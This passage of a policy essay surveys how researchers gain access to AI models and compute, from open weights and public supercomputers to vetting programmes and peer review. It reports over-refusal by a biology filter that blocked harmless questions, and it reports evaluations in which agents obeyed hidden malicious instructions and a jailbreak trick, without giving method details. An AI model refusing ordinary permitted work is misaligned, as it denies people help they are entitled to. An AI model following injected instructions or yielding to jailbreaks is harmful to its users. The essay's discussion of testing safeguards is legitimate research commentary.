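Companies have adopted open-weight models for more ordinary reasons. In October 2025 Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, said the company's customer service agent relied heavily on Qwen, which he described as good, fast and cheap. A small company can make the same choice, and so can a laboratory that needs to run a million queries.

American officials object on security grounds. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that testers had hidden in the material they were working on. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same model complied with 94 per cent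 of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

These results are specific, and others can try to repeat them because the weights are public, although the American government has an interest in promoting American models. The results matter a great deal to a company whose agents read customers' email, but much less to a student who uses a machine with no private data to study how a model does arithmetic. A rule against Chinese models that covered both the company and the student would take away some of the student's best free models.

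Researchers outside the United States may have to choose between using a Chinese model and waiting for permission to use an American one. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reported that the G7 countries were discussing access to American models for "trusted partners" in June, while China's top diplomat called for a global organisation for AI cooperation. Researchers in countries that are not trusted partners have an obvious reason to prefer a model that needs no approval. *Openness in AI development* (Giandana Gigena, 2026), written for the digital rights group Access Now, presents openness as a path to long-term independence.

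That independence is incomplete because it depends on a few companies continuing to publish. Widder and colleagues' argument holds up well here, since open weights have spread the ability to do research much further than the ability to decide what comes next.

### The American research resource

Lending people computing power deals with cost directly. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and teachers computing and other tools from government agencies and companies. Its pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. An older programme, ACCESS, has served people at more than 2,000 institutions. It approves small requests quickly, which suits a first project, and reserves competitive review for large ones.

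A programme that reaches every state can still mostly serve the universities that need it least. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71 per cent of the users of these national resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Nearly all of that period came before the NAIRR pilot, so the figures don't show whether the pilot did better.

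Because the two percentages are close, a user at one of these universities got only about 20 per cent more computing time than a user elsewhere. Most of the concentration therefore came from who used the machines rather than how much time each user received. Whether 71 per cent is too high depends on what share of the people who could use a supercomputer work at these universities, which may well be more than half. But a lecturer who teaches four courses and has no technical staff may never apply, and so may be missing from the programme without having been rejected.

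The current award for ACCESS ends in 2027. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, to run a permanent NAIRR. That money is for operations, so its size is a poor guide to how many chips the permanent resource will have, but it is less than the $45.5 million that a computing department at the 90th percentile spent on research in a single year. Free computing is also less useful to academics who cannot pay a student to use it, and Allen and Taufer report that a grant programme for new academics, which had helped people outside the big research universities, is inactive.

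### Switzerland's public model

In September 2025 Switzerland's two federal technology institutes and its supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model they had trained on Alps, the country's public supercomputer. They published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the data, so outsiders could check what the model had learned from, which Shao and colleagues could not do with Qwen.

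The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion weights, and its makers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, or about 6 × 10^24 in total for this model. Epoch AI counted just over 30 models that had used more than 10^25 operations by mid-2025. Apertus was therefore large by any university's standards but outside that group, and it did not match the best models of its year.

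Most of the people who built Apertus worked at two of Europe's leading technical universities, so Switzerland also gave the largest project to institutions that were already strong. This may have been sensible, since few others could have done it. Anyone can use the published data and code, including people who would never have won time on Alps. The American schemes give many projects smaller amounts of computing, which does more for people with their own ideas but is unlikely to produce a model on this scale.

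### A research commons

Konwinski proposes a larger measure, a "research commons" that would bring together leading researchers from many institutions and give them frontier-scale compute, the newest models and operational staff. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. Participants at a 2026 meeting called Open Frontier resolved to build it.

Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons could not match the budgets of the largest laboratories. He hopes that relative scarcity would push its researchers towards new model designs, safety techniques and tests that the companies overlook. Academics have often done well with little, which gives this hope some support. But it is hard to reconcile with his complaint that universities lack the resources to work at the frontier, because if scarcity were such a good stimulus, they would already be ahead.

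Konwinski does not say how the commons would choose its members. A facility for "the world's best minds" has to identify them somehow, and a committee would probably look at publications and past employers. The commons could remove a barrier for a Stanford professor who would otherwise have to join OpenAI, but a lecturer at a teaching college might find it as hard to enter as the companies. The commons would also need those companies' cooperation to get the newest models, unless it trained its own, which Konwinski estimates costs billions of dollars.

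### Free credits from companies

Companies have begun to give away access. In August 2026 Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 subscriptions for a year. Standard subscriptions are free, and larger ones cost $15 a month. Only the head of a laboratory at an academic or non-profit institution can apply, and can then add the laboratory's other members. Any researcher can separately apply for up to $50,000 in credits for a project. An average run in *TasteVal* cost $282 with Opus 5.5, so $50,000 is the price of about 177 runs, although the credits pay for the model and not for chips.

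By October the credit programme had supported hundreds of projects, and Anthropic had named 20 partner foundations, institutions and research groups from around the world in *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026). The programme probably helps a biologist or mathematician with a small grant more than any other measure here. But the credits are a gift from Anthropic, which scores the applications, checks them for biological risk and describes its decisions as "final and binding". A researcher whose laboratory relies on free credits may have to find other funding when they run out.

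### Vetting security researchers

Researchers who work on dangerous subjects also need vetted access, because money doesn't remove the filters on those subjects. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, an organisation that wants fewer restrictions on security work must prove its identity, describe what it does and confirm that it has certain security controls. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days and places successful applicants in the highest tier they qualify for, out of three: Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access.

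Anthropic considers whether the applicant's work is defensive, and whether Anthropic can confirm who the applicant is and whom the work ultimately serves. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police. It also considers the legal environment where the applicant operates, and the risk that someone there could divert the capability or force the applicant to hand it over.

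That last factor has a plausible purpose, because an honest researcher may be unable to resist a security service. But it means the same person with the same project could qualify in Denmark and fail in a country with a more coercive government, however well they behave. Researchers who live under such governments may also most need to find flaws in the software they use.

Independent researchers can apply for the Defense tier if they have a paid plan. This widens access, since only about 100 American organisations could use Mythos 5 in late June, whereas a verified individual could use Mythos 5.1 in October. Anthropic accepts original photo identification from most governments but not student cards, employee badges or digital copies. The two higher tiers are open only to organisations, and Anthropic reviews new applicants for Specialized Access together with the US government.

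OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A company whose software is widely used meets the last criterion almost automatically, while a student who might become a good security researcher has little to show yet. Individuals can apply for Blue but not Red, and Blue alone does not reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest model. So independent researchers who pass the check get fewer refusals only on somewhat older models, which still leaves them at a disadvantage.

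### Who has been admitted

Neither company's guidance gives the number of applications or refusals by country or type of institution. Public information is fragmentary. VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* lists 16 members of OpenAI's programme from the spring of 2026. All are American companies, seven of them banks or investment firms, and none is a university. But the list is poor evidence about the other members, because companies like to name famous customers and, as Digital Today reported, the programme had thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams by May.

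Anthropic has extended Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software, to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*. If that means sixteen to twenty countries, the average is eight or nine organisations per country, and most countries gained none. The expansion came before the June directive, and when the government let Anthropic start restoring Mythos 5, it went to American organisations first.

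AI companies do not fully control who can use their models. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If a government decides, a company that wants to give more foreign universities access may be unable to.

The companies could settle some of the doubt by publishing how many people applied and how many got in, by country and type of institution. Outsiders could then make the same comparison that researchers make for doctoral admissions. A low share of applicants from Africa would point to a different problem from a low acceptance rate among them.

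### Biology

A company can reduce the harm its filter does to honest researchers either by exempting some people from it or by making it more accurate for everyone. Anthropic took the second approach in August 2026, when it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent.

The filter is a smaller AI system trained on written rules about what to allow. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic rewrote these rules with detailed exemptions for harmless subjects, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the filter. The improvement was overdue, as Constantin shows by quoting one observer who joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

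Most of the benefit went to people who were not doing research. Patients could ask about laboratory results, students could ask about cells, and doctors got more help with clinical work. None of them had to show a passport or belong to an institution. But Anthropic kept its blocks on virology, toxicology and molecular design, where an honest question and a dangerous one can be identical. Making a live vaccine, for example, means growing the germ it protects against. A better filter can't tell identical questions apart, so the company has to find out who is asking.

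Anthropic now does this through a Life Sciences Verification Program, which had enrolled only its first participants in August. OpenAI has admitted people in stages to GPT-Rosalind, its model for biologists. At its launch in April, only qualified business customers in the United States could use it, according to IT Brief UK. OpenAI has since added an academic plan, described in *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, but it is also limited to laboratories at American universities. It excludes the programming interface, which a laboratory would need to run thousands of queries automatically. OpenAI says a later version is for qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners with strong security.

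University laboratories therefore gained access after companies did, and the academic plan is available only in the United States. In April, the Pakistani Digital Rights Foundation asked in *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026) who decides which users are "legitimate" and what happens to researchers outside Western institutions. A biologist in Lahore who wanted GPT-Rosalind could not have applied for the academic plan. She could use an ordinary model with ordinary filters, or an open-weight one.

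Researchers who run into Anthropic's limit on frontier development still have no such programme to apply to.

### Appeals and protection for testers

Vetted researchers can later lose their access. Anthropic says it may "review, narrow, or withdraw" access it has granted, and its guidance doesn't describe a way to appeal. People who test safeguards have particular reason to worry, because they have to make requests that look like misuse, such as asking a model to help with a cyberattack to find out whether it will.

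In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that companies promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and report what they find responsibly. Companies would also stop suspending those people's accounts without recourse. They could do this by letting universities or non-profits vet the testers, or by giving reasons for each suspension and hearing appeals. More than 300 people signed an open letter in support.

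Computer security offers a partial precedent. Many software companies already promise not to sue people who report flaws, and in 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main law against hacking. But that policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it is about security flaws, which may not include a model giving worse medical advice to women.

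Independent vetting would separate the decision about access from the company's commercial interests. An academic who had published an embarrassing result about a model would not have to ask its maker for permission to do more such research. But a scheme run through universities would favour people affiliated with one, much as arXiv's endorsement rule favours people who know an endorser. An appeals process would do more for independent testers, though somebody would have to spend time hearing the cases. Giving a written reason for each refusal would be the easiest measure to adopt. Companies might fear that attackers would learn from detailed reasons how to pass, but they could withhold the details in doubtful cases and still tell an applicant that a document was out of date.

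None of this helps people who can't safely identify themselves. Anthropic normally keeps records of what people do with Mythos models for 30 days to watch for misuse. An opposition activist may reasonably not want a foreign company to hold a copy of their passport and their questions. The Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* calls open-weight models the one thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism. That is an exaggeration, since activists fought it before such models existed, but a model on one's own computer keeps no records for anyone else.

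### Would prestige form again without gatekeepers?

The simplest way to stop reviewers from turning away outsiders would be to let everyone publish and leave readers to judge. In *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* (2021), Remco Heesen and Liam Kofi Bright proposed something close to this: abolishing review before publication. Scientists would post their papers online and get credit based on how the whole field later judged them. Heesen and Bright compared citations to votes, and thought this system would be more democratic than leaving the decision to an editor and a few reviewers.

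Desmond (2024), in *Gatekeeping should be conserved in the open science era*, replies that prestige would form around something else. Scientists publish almost 9,000 articles a day, by his estimate, and nobody can read more than a tiny fraction. They also have to work with people whose competence they can't judge. So they will always need quick signals of what and whom to trust. If a journal's name no longer provides one, they will use another, and it's unclear whether that would be any fairer.

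Citations are the obvious candidate. Desmond points out that people cite papers to criticise them, support a claim or please a reviewer, among other reasons, and that well-connected scientists get cited partly because more people have heard of them. He thinks a citation is less like a vote than a purchase, because it shows that somebody found the paper useful for their own purposes.

He also cites a study by Nielsen and Andersen of how unequal citations have become. The most-cited 1 per cent of authors received about 15 per cent of all citations in 2000 and about 25 per cent in 2015. Yet their output fell from about three papers a year to two, by a count that divided the credit for each paper among its authors. They had far more co-authors, mostly students and temporary researchers in their own laboratories. A senior scientist with a good post can win grants, hire juniors, share the credit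 for their papers and use it to win more grants. Desmond calls scientists who do this with little work of their own "academic rentiers", by analogy with landlords who collect rent and neglect the building.

Search engines would be the other candidate. PubMed, the main database for medicine, ranks papers with software that learns from what people click on. Only about 20 per cent of clicks go to results beyond the first page. If readers favour famous names, the software will rank them higher. Google employs people to rate its general search results and tells them to look for signs such as professional qualifications and editorial review. Desmond takes this as evidence that gatekeepers come back even where nobody planned for them.

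Language models have strengthened this part of his argument since he wrote it. Zhao and colleagues found that models tend to attribute invented references to eminent scientists. If researchers increasingly ask a model what to read, a newcomer's paper could be free to download and still never be recommended.

His evidence about citations is less convincing because it comes from a system that had gatekeepers. The top 1 per cent increased their share between 2000 and 2015 even though nearly every journal used peer review. An abolitionist could argue that peer review adds a second hierarchy to the one citations create, and that removing it would be an improvement even if the other stayed. Desmond answers that journal prestige weakens the effect of citations, because an unknown author can get attention by publishing in a good journal. Both could be right about different fields. Nobody has compared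 a field that abolished peer review with a similar one that kept it.

Desmond also relies on professional norms. A casual reader may ignore a paper because they dislike its conclusion, but a reviewer who rejected it for that reason would be breaking a recognised rule. The large AI conferences give this argument some practical support because they hide authors' names from reviewers, which avoids some of the favouritism that the WSDM experiment found. Everyone who browses arXiv can see the names. But the NeurIPS experiments suggest that outsiders who rely on reviewers for recognition depend heavily on luck.

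A journal can also ask its reviewers to judge papers on fewer criteria. Reviewers for *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which began in 2022 as a sister journal to JMLR, consider whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. Authors do not have to show that their work is important or that it beats the best existing score, and they can submit at any time of year. This suits a small laboratory with a careful experiment on a modest model, the kind of work that Diaz-Rodriguez thinks conferences undervalue.

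Publishing in a newer journal does not make anyone read the paper, and a hiring committee may still look for NeurIPS papers first. JMLR overcame the same problem with the help of the well-known researchers who moved to it in 2001. Senior researchers could similarly help the newer journal by sending it good work and counting its papers when they hire.
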